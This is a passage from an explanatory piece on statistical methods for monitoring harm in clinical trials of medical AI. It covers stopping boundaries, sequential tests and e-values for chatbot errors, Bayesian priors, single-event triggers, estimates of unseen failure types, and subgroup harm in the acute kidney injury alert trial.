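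In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared three of the drugs with placebo. The investigators were so confident that the drugs would help that they proposed to test only for benefit, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitoring board lowered this rate to 2.5% and added a boundary for harm, also at 2.5%. DeMets and Friedman describe these changes in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

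By April 1989 there had been 48 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests, 35 of them among patients on the drugs. The z-score was −3.22, past the boundary for harm of −2.97, though the trial had recorded only 16% of the expected events. The board first checked whether the pills had been mislabelled or the randomisation had failed, and found no sign of either. It then recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The trial continued with the third, moricizine, for which the board allowed a false-alarm rate of 5% for harm but kept 2.5% for benefit.

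Sponsors of medical AI can easily repeat the mistake of the investigators who felt certain that suppressing irregular heartbeats would help patients. In a trial of a sepsis alert, giving antibiotics sooner seems similarly certain to help. In both cases, the quick measure may not match what happens to patients, so a trial needs a stopping boundary for harm even if its sponsor believes the alert can only help.

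### Futility

A trial may also stop because it has little chance of showing a benefit. Committees often judge this by conditional power, the probability of a statistically significant benefit at the end, given the results so far and an assumption about the remaining data. Ellenberg and Shaw, in *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility*, give 10% to 20% as a common threshold below which to consider stopping.

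One hypothetical trial is designed to show that a drug raises survival from 25% to 50%. If the drug is slightly behind after a quarter of the patients, the trial still has a 63% chance of ending with a statistically significant benefit, assuming that the remaining patients respond as the designers hoped. This chance, called conditional power, is 17% if the trend is similar at the halfway point. Repeated checks for futility do not create false claims of benefit, but they can end the trial of a product that works. "Beta spending" limits this risk in the same way that alpha spending limits false alarms.

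Futility is a poor reason to stop if the product is already in wide use. Ellenberg and Shaw note that doctors may need firm evidence before they give up a familiar treatment. The same is probably true of an alert that hundreds of hospitals have installed.

### A worked example: severe errors by a chatbot

Comparing trial arms helps little with an error that can occur only in the AI arm. Suppose a trial gives a chatbot to patients recovering from heart surgery. Reviewers who do not know the patients' outcomes decide whether each patient received a severe error, defined as advice that could plausibly lead to death or lasting injury. The sponsor and the committee agree that severe errors are acceptable in 1% of patients but not in 3%. These percentages are ethical judgements that statistics cannot determine.

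They also agree that the rule should have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if the true rate is 1%, and a 20% chance of failing to detect a true rate of 3%. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test for this kind of problem.

The test compares how well the two rates explain the results so far. If x of the first n patients had a severe error, the probability of that exact sequence is 0.03ˣ × 0.97ⁿ⁻ˣ at the unacceptable rate and 0.01ˣ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ˣ at the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

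3ˣ × (0.97/0.99)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The ratio starts at 1. Each patient with a severe error triples it, and each patient without one lowers it by about 2%.

The design should pause 80% of trials at the unacceptable 3% rate and 5% of trials at the acceptable 1% rate, so the trial pauses when the ratio reaches 80% divided by 5%, or 16. Every sequence of results that ends in a pause is then at least 16 times as likely at the 3% rate as at the 1% rate, which makes a pause overall about 16 times as likely too. The test accepts the 1% rate if the ratio falls to 20% divided by 95%, or about 0.21.

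Taking logarithms turns the upper boundary into a straight line. The condition becomes 1.0986x − 0.0204(n − x) ≥ 2.7726, which rearranges to:

x ≥ 2.48 + 0.0182n

The line is at 4.30 severe errors after 100 patients, 6.13 after 200 and 7.95 after 300, so the trial pauses if there have been 5 by 100 patients, 7 by 200 or 8 by 300. It also pauses if there are 3 within the first 28 patients. 77 patients in a row without a severe error would be enough to accept the 1% rate.

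Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, if the true rate is one of the two that the test compares, no other test with the same or lower error rates needs fewer patients on average. A research nurse can also do the calculation with a printed table, which matters if reviewers classify errors every week.

### Looking as often as one likes

Wald's lower boundary is awkward for safety monitoring because a committee is unlikely to stop counting severe errors after 77 patients without one. The software, the patients or the way people use the chatbot could change later. But if the committee keeps counting, a trial that would have ended with a clean result could still raise a false alarm. The threshold of 16 then guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 16, or 6.25%. Raising the threshold to 20 brings the maximum back to 5%.

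The likelihood ratio used this way is an example of an e-value. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, explain the idea as a bet against the assumption that all is well. A gambler starts with $1 and, for each patient, bets about 2% of the money in hand on a severe error. If the patient has one, the gambler's money triples. Otherwise the gambler loses the stake and keeps 0.97/0.99 of the money. At an error rate of 1%, each bet multiplies the money by an average of 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the gambler has $1 on average however long the game lasts.

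If more than 1 gambler in 20 reached $20 and stopped there, their money alone would bring the average above $1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, whether the committee checks the data once a year or after every patient. Mathematicians call this Ville's inequality. If the true error rate is below 1%, the odds are against the gambler and the 5% limit still holds.

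The new line is 2.68 + 0.0182n. It gives the same limits as before after 100 and 200 patients (5 and 7 errors), but after 300 the limit is 9 errors instead of 8. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, note that such a test is equivalent to Wald's without the lower boundary. They also note the practical advantage that researchers can extend a trial that ended without a clear answer and keep multiplying from where they stopped.

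The chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the trial runs. In a trial with 300 chatbot patients, it is about 2.5% if the true rate of severe errors is 1%. If the true rate is 3%, the trial would pause about 70% of the time, and half of all such trials would pause within about 180 patients. By then, five or six patients would typically have had a severe error. About 30% of trials at the 3% rate would reach 300 patients without a pause, so completing a trial of this size without one does not show that the chatbot is acceptable.

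E-values can also be less sensitive than group-sequential designs when the schedule of analyses is known. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a two-arm trial with 20 equally spaced looks at the data. A group-sequential boundary detected a real benefit in 86.1% of trials and an e-value in 72.3%. When monitoring was continuous, the e-value detected the benefit more often. For a committee that meets four times on fixed dates, a group-sequential design is probably better, but e-values suit a running count of errors.

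Reviewers may classify obvious errors within days and leave uneventful conversations for later, which would make the error rate look too high. The statistician can prevent this by adding patients to the calculation in a fixed order, once their reviews are complete.

A long good record also delays the alarm if the chatbot gets worse. After 200 patients without a severe error, the trial would pause only if 7 of the next 37 had one. If the sponsor changes the software during the trial, the statistician should restart the calculation for the new version. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the protocol should divide the 5% false-alarm probability among the expected versions.

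### Bayesian rules and their dependence on the prior

A committee may find it more natural to ask how likely the chatbot's error rate is to be unacceptable. Bayesian methods estimate this probability by starting with a prior, which describes how probable each rate seemed before the trial, and updating it with the results. The committee pauses the trial when the updated (posterior) probability of an unacceptable rate passes a threshold.

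In the simplest version, the rate of severe errors is either 1% or 3%. The posterior odds that it is 3% are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is about 35 after 5 severe errors in 100 patients. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the prior if the trial pauses when the posterior probability of the 3% rate reaches 95%.

| Prior probability that the rate is 3% | Posterior probability after 5 errors in 100 patients | Errors in 100 patients needed for a pause |
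|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 80% | 7 |
| 2% | 42% | 8 |

A sponsor confident in its product could therefore let three more patients have a severe error before the trial paused. The probability still depends on the prior if the rate can take any value. A prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives a 92% probability that the true rate exceeds 3%. A prior with an average of 1%, weighted as if it came from 100 earlier patients, gives 45%.

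Real trials have had the same difficulty. In VEST, a trial of the heart failure drug vesnarinone, early results on deaths were unfavorable to the drug. Ellenberg and Shaw report that the chance of the trial still ending with a positive result, calculated halfway through, was 28% with a prior based on an earlier successful trial, but under 0.01% with a prior that gave equal weight to a wide range of effects.

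Some Bayesians see a stopping rule's dependence on its prior as a strength, because a committee should use what it already knows. This is fair when there is good evidence from similar patients, but a new AI system often lacks such evidence. In that case, it would be safer to calculate the result under several priors, including one that a sceptic would accept, and to specify before the trial which of them can trigger a pause.

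According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, Bayesian rules are immune to the problem of repeated looks only under specific conditions, and the belief some people hold that they are immune in general is folklore. In the simulation by Sokolova and Sokolov, a rule that declared success whenever the posterior probability passed 97.5% gave false positives in about 13.5% of trials over 20 looks. Reducing this rate to 2.5% required a threshold of about 99.8%. A posterior probability can still be a reasonable summary of the evidence, but a committee that also wants a known false-alarm rate has to check that rate by simulation.

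### A safety rule from COVID-19 trials

Early in the pandemic, trials recruited so quickly that monitoring committees might have to review safety every week, although they had almost no experience of the disease. *Data monitoring committees for clinical trials evaluating treatments of COVID-19* (Mütze and Friede, 2020) proposed a deliberately simple rule. At each review, the statistician estimates the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly deaths or other serious events occur in the two arms. A ratio above 1 means they occur faster with the new treatment. The rule is to stop the trial if the ratio is significantly above 1 at a fixed level, such as 2.5% or 5%, with no correction for the number of reviews.

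The rule raises more false alarms but is more likely to detect harm early. Mütze and Friede simulated trials of 500 and 1,000 patients, with eight weeks of recruitment and four weeks of follow-up for each patient. In the control arm, 15% had a serious event. With weekly tests, a harmless treatment triggered the rule in about 10% of trials at the 2.5% level and about 20% at the 5% level. Mathematically, the rule is a Pocock boundary with a higher overall false-alarm rate. Mütze and Friede note that there is no agreed limit on that rate for safety, so trial designers have to choose one by weighing false alarms against missed harms.

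Fast AI trials, such as the one in Kenyan clinics, also need quick reviews. But the rule would not transfer directly, because treatment failed in only about 2% of patients in the Kenyan trial, so early reviews would have had few events to compare. If a trial randomises clinicians or wards, the test must also account for similarities between patients in the same cluster, or it will produce even more false alarms.

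The choice of event also matters. Mütze and Friede warn that a treatment can appear to reduce the need for ventilation because more patients die before they need it. Similarly, a chatbot that keeps patients at home when they should be in hospital could appear to reduce readmissions because some of them die at home. Counting deaths and readmissions together as one outcome avoids mistaking these deaths for a benefit.

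### The costs of stopping too early and too late

Early results can change even without new patients. When the CAST board first saw results, in September 1988, one arm had 3 sudden deaths and the other had 19, a difference that would have crossed the boundary for harm. The board did not know which arm had the drugs and decided that 22 events were too few to act on. DeMets and Friedman report that a full check of the clinics at that date would have found 10 deaths against 22, which would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had ended the trial, the evidence would soon have weakened, and many doctors would probably have kept prescribing the drugs.

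Incomplete reviews can also end the trial of a useful treatment. LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer trial, stopped for futility based on the investigators' own assessments of whether the disease had progressed. The final analysis, which used central reviewers' assessments and longer follow-up, showed a significant benefit. An AI trial that counts severe errors before independent reviewers have confirmed them runs the same risk.

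Trials that stop early because of an extreme result tend to overestimate the effect, because the committee is more likely to stop when chance has made the difference between groups look larger than it is. Another hospital deciding whether to switch off the same software should expect the true harm to be somewhat smaller than the trial's estimate.

Patients can be harmed while a monitoring board waits for results to cross a stopping boundary. When the CAST board reviewed moricizine in April 1991, 12 patients on the drug had died suddenly during the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 on placebo. The results had not crossed the boundary for harm, and the board voted to continue for three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the board recommended ending the trial. The VEST board also let its trial continue while deaths were trending higher on vesnarinone, partly because the trend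 had not crossed the boundary for harm and partly because patients taking the drug reported a better quality of life. The final results showed that vesnarinone increased mortality.

The strength of evidence a stopping rule requires should depend on what happens when it is triggered. Ending a trial is hard to reverse, while pausing a chatbot for a week so clinicians can read five conversations is much less disruptive, especially if patients can still ring a nurse. A trial could therefore pause at an e-value of 10, so that 4 severe errors in 100 patients would trigger the pause instead of 5. The chance of a false alarm would be at most 10%, and the committee could require stronger evidence before recommending a permanent end.

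### Why committees treat boundaries as guides

The CAST board did not want to be bound by its boundary for harm, so it called the boundary "advisory". Mütze and Friede describe non-binding safety boundaries as established practice. One reason is that a boundary normally covers one outcome, while the committee also sees other harms, data quality and any benefits that may justify continuing.

A committee may also have good reason to act sooner than the rule requires. In the chatbot example, severe errors in the first two patients would raise the likelihood ratio only to 9, so the trial would continue under the rule. The committee should still read both conversations right away, without waiting for a third error. If the chatbot had given both patients the same wrong advice about a blood thinner, it would probably do so again, so the cause of the errors would matter more than their number.

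Discretion also carries a risk, because committee members can explain away a result they did not expect. A written boundary does not prevent this, but it means they must explain why a trial should continue after crossing it. The protocol could require them to record that explanation in the minutes of the closed session, which FDA can read after the trial. Committees have less freedom with boundaries for benefit, because declaring success when a trial has not crossed its boundary removes the protection against false claims of benefit.

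### The harm must have a name and a count

All these methods assume that the harm was named before the trial and is measured reliably during it. Measurement can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the chatbot makes severe errors in 3% of patients but reviewers find only half of them. The recorded rate is then 1.5%, which is below the 1.82% at which the likelihood ratio stays level on average. The ratio would therefore tend to fall as the trial went on, and enrolling more patients would tend to strengthen the false evidence that the chatbot is safe.

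The sponsor can test for this by having a second team review a random sample of conversations without seeing the first team's decisions. If the second team finds many severe errors that the first team missed, the sponsor needs to lower the thresholds or improve the reviews. Such checks don't help with a harm that nobody thought to define, or one confined to a group of patients whom nobody analysed separately, because there is no count to compare with a boundary.

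## What can be detected when the harm was not foreseen

A trial records deaths, hospital admissions and complaints whether or not anyone predicted them, so its records may include harms from a failure mode that nobody foresaw. The number of patients limits what a committee can learn from these records, and severely limits what it can learn about rare harms.

### What a clean record rules out

If none of n patients experiences a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the harm affects each patient independently with probability p, the chance that none of the n patients experiences it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

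If 500 patients use an AI system without a serious event, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate at 3/500, or 0.6%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to 0.9%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes that the choice of confidence level can affect how researchers interpret a small pilot. The rule also works for subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence. If 40 of the 500 patients have limited English, the 95% limit for that group is about 7%.

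The rule of three gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the AI tool. With 4,693 patients in the AI arm, the rule would put the rate of serious harm from the tool below about 1 in 1,600. That limit holds only if the reviewers would have recognised every such harm, and they could easily overlook one caused by an unknown failure mode.

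### What a review after 1,000 patients can show

Comparing the arms avoids this problem, because nobody has to judge what caused each event. Suppose a committee meets after 1,000 patients, 500 in each arm, and serious adverse events occur in 0.35% of control patients, about the rate in the Kenyan clinics. The control arm will average 1.75 events, and so will the AI arm if the system is harmless. If the system triples the rate, the AI arm will average 5.25 events, bringing the average total for both arms to seven.

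If a trial has exactly seven serious events and the system is harmless, each event is equally likely to be in either arm. The chance that all seven are in the AI arm is then 1 in 128, or 0.8%, and the chance that six or more are is 8 in 128, or 6.3%. A one-sided exact test at the 5% level therefore detects harm only if all seven are in the AI arm. If the system triples the rate of serious events, each event has a three in four chance of being in the AI arm. The chance that all seven are is 0.75⁷, or about 13%, so the committee would usually miss the harm.

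Fixing the total at seven events simplifies the calculation, but in practice the total varies, and some totals make detection easier. With eight events, for example, the test can still detect the harm if one of them is in the control arm. Averaged over the possible totals, the chance of detection is about 22%. The calculation also assumes a single analysis, complete reports and patients whose outcomes are independent, and these assumptions mostly make the committee's chance of detecting the harm look higher than it would be. There is also a 12% chance that the AI arm would have no more events than the control arm, a result many people would find reassuring.

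The table shows roughly how many patients the same test needs for an 80% chance of detecting harm, starting from a rate of 0.35%.

| Effect on the rate of serious events | Patients needed in both arms together |
|---|---|
| Triples it | 4,000 |
| Doubles it | 11,000 |
| Raises it by half | 37,000 |
| Raises it by a quarter | 130,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that detecting modest differences in rare events would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

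### Outcomes that need no named cause

A committee can improve its chances of detecting unforeseen harm by counting deaths, hospital admissions and unplanned visits from any cause. These counts can reveal harm from a wrong reply, an alert that distracted a nurse, or something nobody imagined.

Most of these events, however, have nothing to do with the AI system. If 10% of heart failure patients return to hospital within a month without a chatbot, and the chatbot causes one extra readmission per 200 patients, then a trial with 500 patients in each arm will have about 50 readmissions in the arm without the chatbot and 52 or 53 in the arm with it. No statistical test can reliably distinguish those numbers. A rise in admissions may even be a benefit if the system is finding patients who need treatment, so the committee has to consider admissions together with deaths and the reasons for admission.

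Missing patients can also distort the comparison. Agweyu and colleagues lost contact with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm. The AI arm had slightly fewer recorded serious events, but it would have had more if four of its 61 missing patients had unrecorded admissions and none of the 29 in the control arm did. Nothing suggests that this happened, but because it could, a closed report should put losses to follow-up next to the events.

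Statisticians have developed more refined methods for detecting adverse events that nobody named in advance. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* reviews 18 methods that use the way adverse events fall into related groups. With these methods, small excesses of nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea can together count as stronger evidence than any one alone. The review found little sign that trials are adopting them. *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data* (Phillips, Sauzet and Cornelius, 2020) likewise reports that trials rarely analyse harms statistically and rely mostly on frequency tables.

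Adverse event dictionaries may suit AI less well than drugs because they largely group events by organ. That makes sense for a drug that damages the liver. But a chatbot that persuades people to wait too long to seek care could harm one patient's heart and another's kidneys, and the two events would be put in different groups. Grouping events by what went wrong in the patient's care, such as a delay or a missed dose, would probably work better, but the trial team would have to devise the categories.

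### Frequent errors as early warnings

Errors are much more common than injuries, so evidence about them accumulates faster. If a chatbot gives an unsafe reply to 4% of patients and one in 20 of those patients comes to serious harm, then among 500 patients, 20 would receive an unsafe reply and one would be seriously injured. If the error rate doubled, the committee would see 40 patients with unsafe replies, which is hard to overlook, but only two with serious injuries, which could easily be chance. The committee can also track other frequent events, such as overridden alerts, unanswered check-ins and slow responses to alerts. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, even if nobody knows the cause.

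This warning works only while the proportion of errors that lead to injury stays the same. If patients come to trust the chatbot and stop checking its advice with a nurse, serious harm might follow one unsafe reply in five instead of one in 20. Injuries would then quadruple with no change in the error count. Harm that involves no recognisable error would not appear in the count.

### Pausing after a single event

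Some events are so serious and unusual that one occurrence is enough to trigger a response. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* (Back, Choi and Youn, November 2026) contains a detailed set of such triggers for a trial in South Korea. The trial will randomise 86 elite athletes who may be anxious before competitions. Half will talk three times a week for four weeks to an app that estimates tension from their voices and uses the estimate to choose exercises such as paced breathing or positive self-talk. The other half will listen to a wordless relaxation recording.

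The trial has no DMC. Back and colleagues explain that it is small and short, has one centre and a non-invasive intervention, and includes no interim analysis of benefit. This is reasonable, because a committee could learn little by comparing arms of 43 athletes each. Even if no athlete in the AI arm were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 7%. The protocol relies instead on the investigators, a study psychiatrist and the IRB to respond to individual events. Software scans the session transcripts for signs of suicidal distress and grades the risk from 1 to 3. At level 3, the team immediately notifies the athlete's emergency contact.

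Any one of the events in the table suspends enrolment and all further sessions.

| Event | What the trigger depends on |
|---|---|
| Two level 3 alerts across the trial | The software recognises the risk |
| A suicide attempt or death by suicide in either arm | The team hears about it |
| A psychiatric admission | The psychiatrist judges it at least possibly related to taking part |
| Any other serious adverse event | The psychiatrist judges it at least possibly related to taking part |
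| A level 3 risk that the software missed | A clinician finds it in a transcript |

The lead investigator must suspend the trial on the day the team recognises the event, tell the IRB within 24 hours and send it a report within five working days. Enrolment resumes only if the IRB agrees.

The trigger for other serious adverse events is the most useful for unforeseen harm because it does not specify the event. But it applies only if somebody suspects a connection with the app, and a psychiatrist may have no reason to suspect one if the route to harm is unfamiliar. Requiring a pause for every serious adverse event, related or not, would remove the need for that judgement, and in a trial this small it would probably cause few unnecessary pauses.

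The trigger for missed risks depends on how many transcripts clinicians read. They will audit a random 10% of sessions, plus every session in the week before a level 2 or level 3 alert, an adverse event or a withdrawal for psychological reasons. A missed warning that leads to no visible event has about a one in ten chance of being in the random sample. If all 43 athletes in the AI arm complete their 12 sessions, there will be 516 transcripts, about 52 of them in that sample. Clinicians could read all 516 in a trial of this size, though not in one with thousands of patients.

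The first trigger could suspend the trial too readily. Before enrolment starts, the software must detect at least 95% of level 3 examples in a test, but the protocol sets no limit on false alarms. Back and colleagues deliberately left out a limit, reasoning that a false alarm only produces a supportive message and takes up a clinician's time. But the rule counts alerts without saying that the psychiatrist must confirm them first. If 1% of sessions produced a false level 3 alert, the trial would have about a 96% chance of reaching two alerts.

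Single-event triggers work best for events that rarely happen without the AI system. If an event normally affects one person in 10,000 during the trial period, a trigger for it would have less than a 1% chance of pausing a harmless trial of 86 people, but a 63% chance of pausing a harmless trial of 10,000. A rule to pause after any death would have been useless in the sepsis trial described earlier, where 210 patients had died by the first interim analysis. Single-event triggers also cannot detect a modest rise in common events, since no single case looks unusual.

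### Estimating how many failure types are still unseen

A committee may also want to know how complete its list of failure modes is. An estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a partial answer. The trial team sorts the recorded failures into types, counts the types that have occurred exactly once, and divides that count by the total number of recorded failures. The result estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* explains this estimate for animal species.

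If a chatbot trial has recorded 40 failures, and 8 of them are of types seen only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 8/40, or 20%. This is because 8 of the 40 failures would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 39.

Software testers already use this approach. *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing, running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find faults. In one example, after 12 hours of testing, the estimated chance that the next input would make the program do something new was 7 in a million. That is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would expose a new security flaw. Makers of medical devices have a related problem when they watch people try out a product and list the difficulties. *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices* (Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues, 2020)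 describes an adjustment, based on the Good-Turing estimate, that engineers use in these tests. Used on its own, the adjustment tends to make the list look more complete than it is, partly because some problems are much harder to find than others.

No clinical trial appears to have used the Good-Turing estimate to monitor safety. Trying it would take little work, since it needs only a classified list of failures, but 40 failures are too few for a precise answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical limit on the error: with 95% confidence, an estimate based on N observations is within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/N) of the truth. For 40 failures, that is 83 percentage points either way, so an estimate of 20% (8 out of 40) would not rule out any true value. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 points at the same confidence would take about 2,600 failures. This limit covers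 the worst case, and the real error is usually much smaller. But even if 8 out of 40 is treated as an ordinary proportion, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 36%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the failures. If reviewers decide that the eight unmatched failures are really four pairs, the estimate falls from 20% to zero, although the chatbot has not changed. A similar problem affects *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), which extends the method to the data behind machine-learning systems. The paper sorted 275 hospital admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code and estimated that about 95% of admissions belong to categories with fewer than five examples. Broader categories would give a lower figure. The sample was also tiny for medical AI, so the result is weak evidence about the systems that hospitals use.

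A trial team could reduce the problem by writing the rules for classifying failures before the trial and having someone who does not know the running estimate apply them. The trend in the estimate would then be more informative than any single value. If the estimate is still 20% after 200 failures, new types of failure are still appearing, and the committee should not treat its list as nearly complete. A low estimate is weaker evidence, because it covers only failures that reviewers can recognise and does not indicate how severe the next new type will be.

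### Harm concealed in an average

Even a large trial that counts the right outcome can overlook harm if the committee sees only totals. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomised 6,030 patients whose kidney function had suddenly declined, at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System in the United States. For half the patients, an alert appeared when a doctor or another clinician who could write orders opened the record. It offered to add the diagnosis and linked to a list of tests. A fixed rule about creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, triggered the alert, so the trial did not test machine learning. As with an AI alert, though, the alert's effect on patients depended on how clinicians responded.

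Overall, the alert made no clear difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Deaths alone were also similar overall, but a difference appeared when Wilson and colleagues analysed the hospitals separately.

| Hospitals | Deaths with the alert | Deaths without it | Relative risk of death (95% interval) |
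|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | Not significant |

The non-teaching hospitals had only 765 of the 6,030 patients, so the slightly lower death rate in the teaching hospitals cancelled out their excess.

An external monitoring board assessed the trial four times, including one formal interim analysis at the halfway point. None of these analyses looked at the hospitals separately. The guidelines called for stopping if the interim analysis gave a P value of 0.005 or less for harm. (The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the alert had no effect.) A breakdown by hospital would probably not have met that threshold either. If half of the deaths in the non-teaching hospitals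 had occurred by then, in the same proportions, there would have been about 30 deaths against 16, and the P value would have been about 0.035. That difference would still have given the board good reason to ask questions and schedule another review.

It is uncertain whether the alert caused any deaths. The evidence for harm is that the final P value for deaths in the non-teaching hospitals was 0.003, and that adjusting for differences between patients lowered the relative risk but still left it at 1.58. In the two years before the trial, similar patients in those hospitals had a death rate of 8.6%, the same as in the control arm, which makes it less likely that the control arm's rate was low by chance.

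This finding could be due to chance, because researchers who examine many subgroups will find some striking results even when there is no real effect. If the alert did nothing, 20 independent comparisons would still produce at least one P value of 0.003 or less about 6% of the time. Wilson and colleagues had planned to look at each hospital, but they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that when a treatment seems to help one group and harm another, the finding often fails to replicate.

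Nobody has found a mechanism either. Wilson and colleagues tested whether extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician or the burden of other alerts could account for the deaths, and none did. They describe the finding as a hypothesis and say it is too early to attribute the deaths to the hospitals' non-teaching status. Yet they write that the assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed the trial to go ahead without patients' consent, "proved incorrect". Their evidence supports the weaker claim that there is good reason to doubt the assumption.

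Later research has not settled the matter. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found that alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury but not with fewer deaths. These pooled averages could hide the same split between hospitals.

The trial also shows the risk of relying on process measures. Patients with the alert were more likely to have their kidney injury documented (70.0% against 63.0%) and to have their creatinine measured again. A committee that tracked only these measures would have concluded that care was improving. Because the trial also counted deaths, it could detect the excess deaths without anyone knowing the mechanism.

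### Searching for the harmed group during a trial

Hospital type is easy to check once someone thinks of it. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) developed a method called CLASH, described in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, that looks for a harmed group without anyone having to specify which group to examine. To measure the problem, they first simulated a trial of 2,000 people with one interim analysis. When the treatment harmed only 10% of participants and had no effect on the rest, a standard O'Brien-Fleming boundary stopped the trial less than 20% of the time, even if the harm was large.

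At each interim analysis, CLASH first uses machine learning to estimate the effect of the treatment on each participant, based on characteristics such as age or location. It leaves out the participant's own result when making the estimate, so that one unlucky outcome cannot make that person look like a member of a harmed group. It then converts the estimate into a weight between 0 and 1:

w = 1 − Φ((δ − τ)/σ)

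Here τ is the estimated harm, σ is its standard error, δ is the smallest harm worth detecting and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ is 0.1 and σ is 0.2, a participant with an estimated harm of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.98, and one with an estimated harm of zero gets 0.31. As data accumulate and σ shrinks, the second weight approaches zero.

Finally, the statistician runs an ordinary stopping test in which each participant counts according to their weight. People who appear to be at risk count more, so the other participants dilute the evidence of harm less.

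Adam and colleagues simulated trials of 4,000 people in which an eighth of participants belonged to the harmed group. CLASH stopped these trials much more often than the standard tests did, and it did not stop harmless trials more often. When the harm was large, it did as well as a test given the harmed group in advance. They also ran CLASH on data from a technology company's test of a software update on 500,000 users. The update had made the experience worse in some regions and better in others. CLASH would have stopped that test after 40,000 users, compared with 60,000 for the standard method.

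None of this work used data from a real clinical trial, and most medical AI trials are much smaller than the software test. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that CLASH may work poorly with very small samples, such as 200 people, or with hundreds of characteristics per person. They designed it only to detect harm, so a committee cannot use it to judge benefit or futility. Rare events are also difficult to analyze, because a committee with seven serious events among 1,000 patients has almost no data for estimating who is at risk.

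The kidney trial is a more promising case because 13% of its patients were in the two non-teaching hospitals, close to the share in the simulations. But the excess of deaths in those hospitals was equivalent to only about 0.2 standard deviations. Adam and colleagues simulated harms of up to one standard deviation, and CLASH offered less improvement when the harm was small. CLASH also assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, which is doubtful when they share a hospital.

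CLASH can find a harmed group only through characteristics recorded in the trial. If a chatbot is dangerous for people who share a phone with a relative, and nobody asked about sharing, CLASH cannot identify them as a group. A committee would often do better to choose in advance a few groups for which the intervention could plausibly work differently, such as hospitals with fewer staff at night or patients who need an interpreter. It should then receive reports of deaths and other serious events in those groups at every review, which takes little extra work.

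### When one fault reaches many patients

The calculations so far mostly treat each patient as a separate test of the AI system. This is roughly true for many drug reactions, because they depend on each patient's body, but software can fail for many patients at once. If a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in new units, every patient whose score uses that test may receive a wrong result on the same day. In the Kenyan trial, a single configuration error produced 45 protocol violations.

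Statisticians measure the loss of information from related patients with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients in each cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike their outcomes are. It is 0 if outcomes are no more alike within a cluster than between clusters, and 1 if all patients in the same cluster have the same outcome. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide the same information.

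Suppose 500 patients use an alert on ten wards of 50, and the correlation between outcomes on the same ward (ρ) is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, so the 500 patients provide about as much information as 145 independent patients. If none has a serious event, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2% for the event rate, instead of the 0.6% it would give for 500 independent patients. This calculation is approximate, but it shows that even a small correlation can make the absence of events much weaker evidence that they are rare.

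If every patient in the AI arm uses the same version of the software, the whole arm may be one cluster with respect to a shared fault. The effective number of independent patients then cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the intracluster correlation, however many enrol. If ρ is 0.01, 1,000 patients in the arm provide as much information as 91 independent patients, and 10,000 provide as much as 99. The committee cannot estimate this ρ from a single version in a single trial, because it has no other cluster for comparison.

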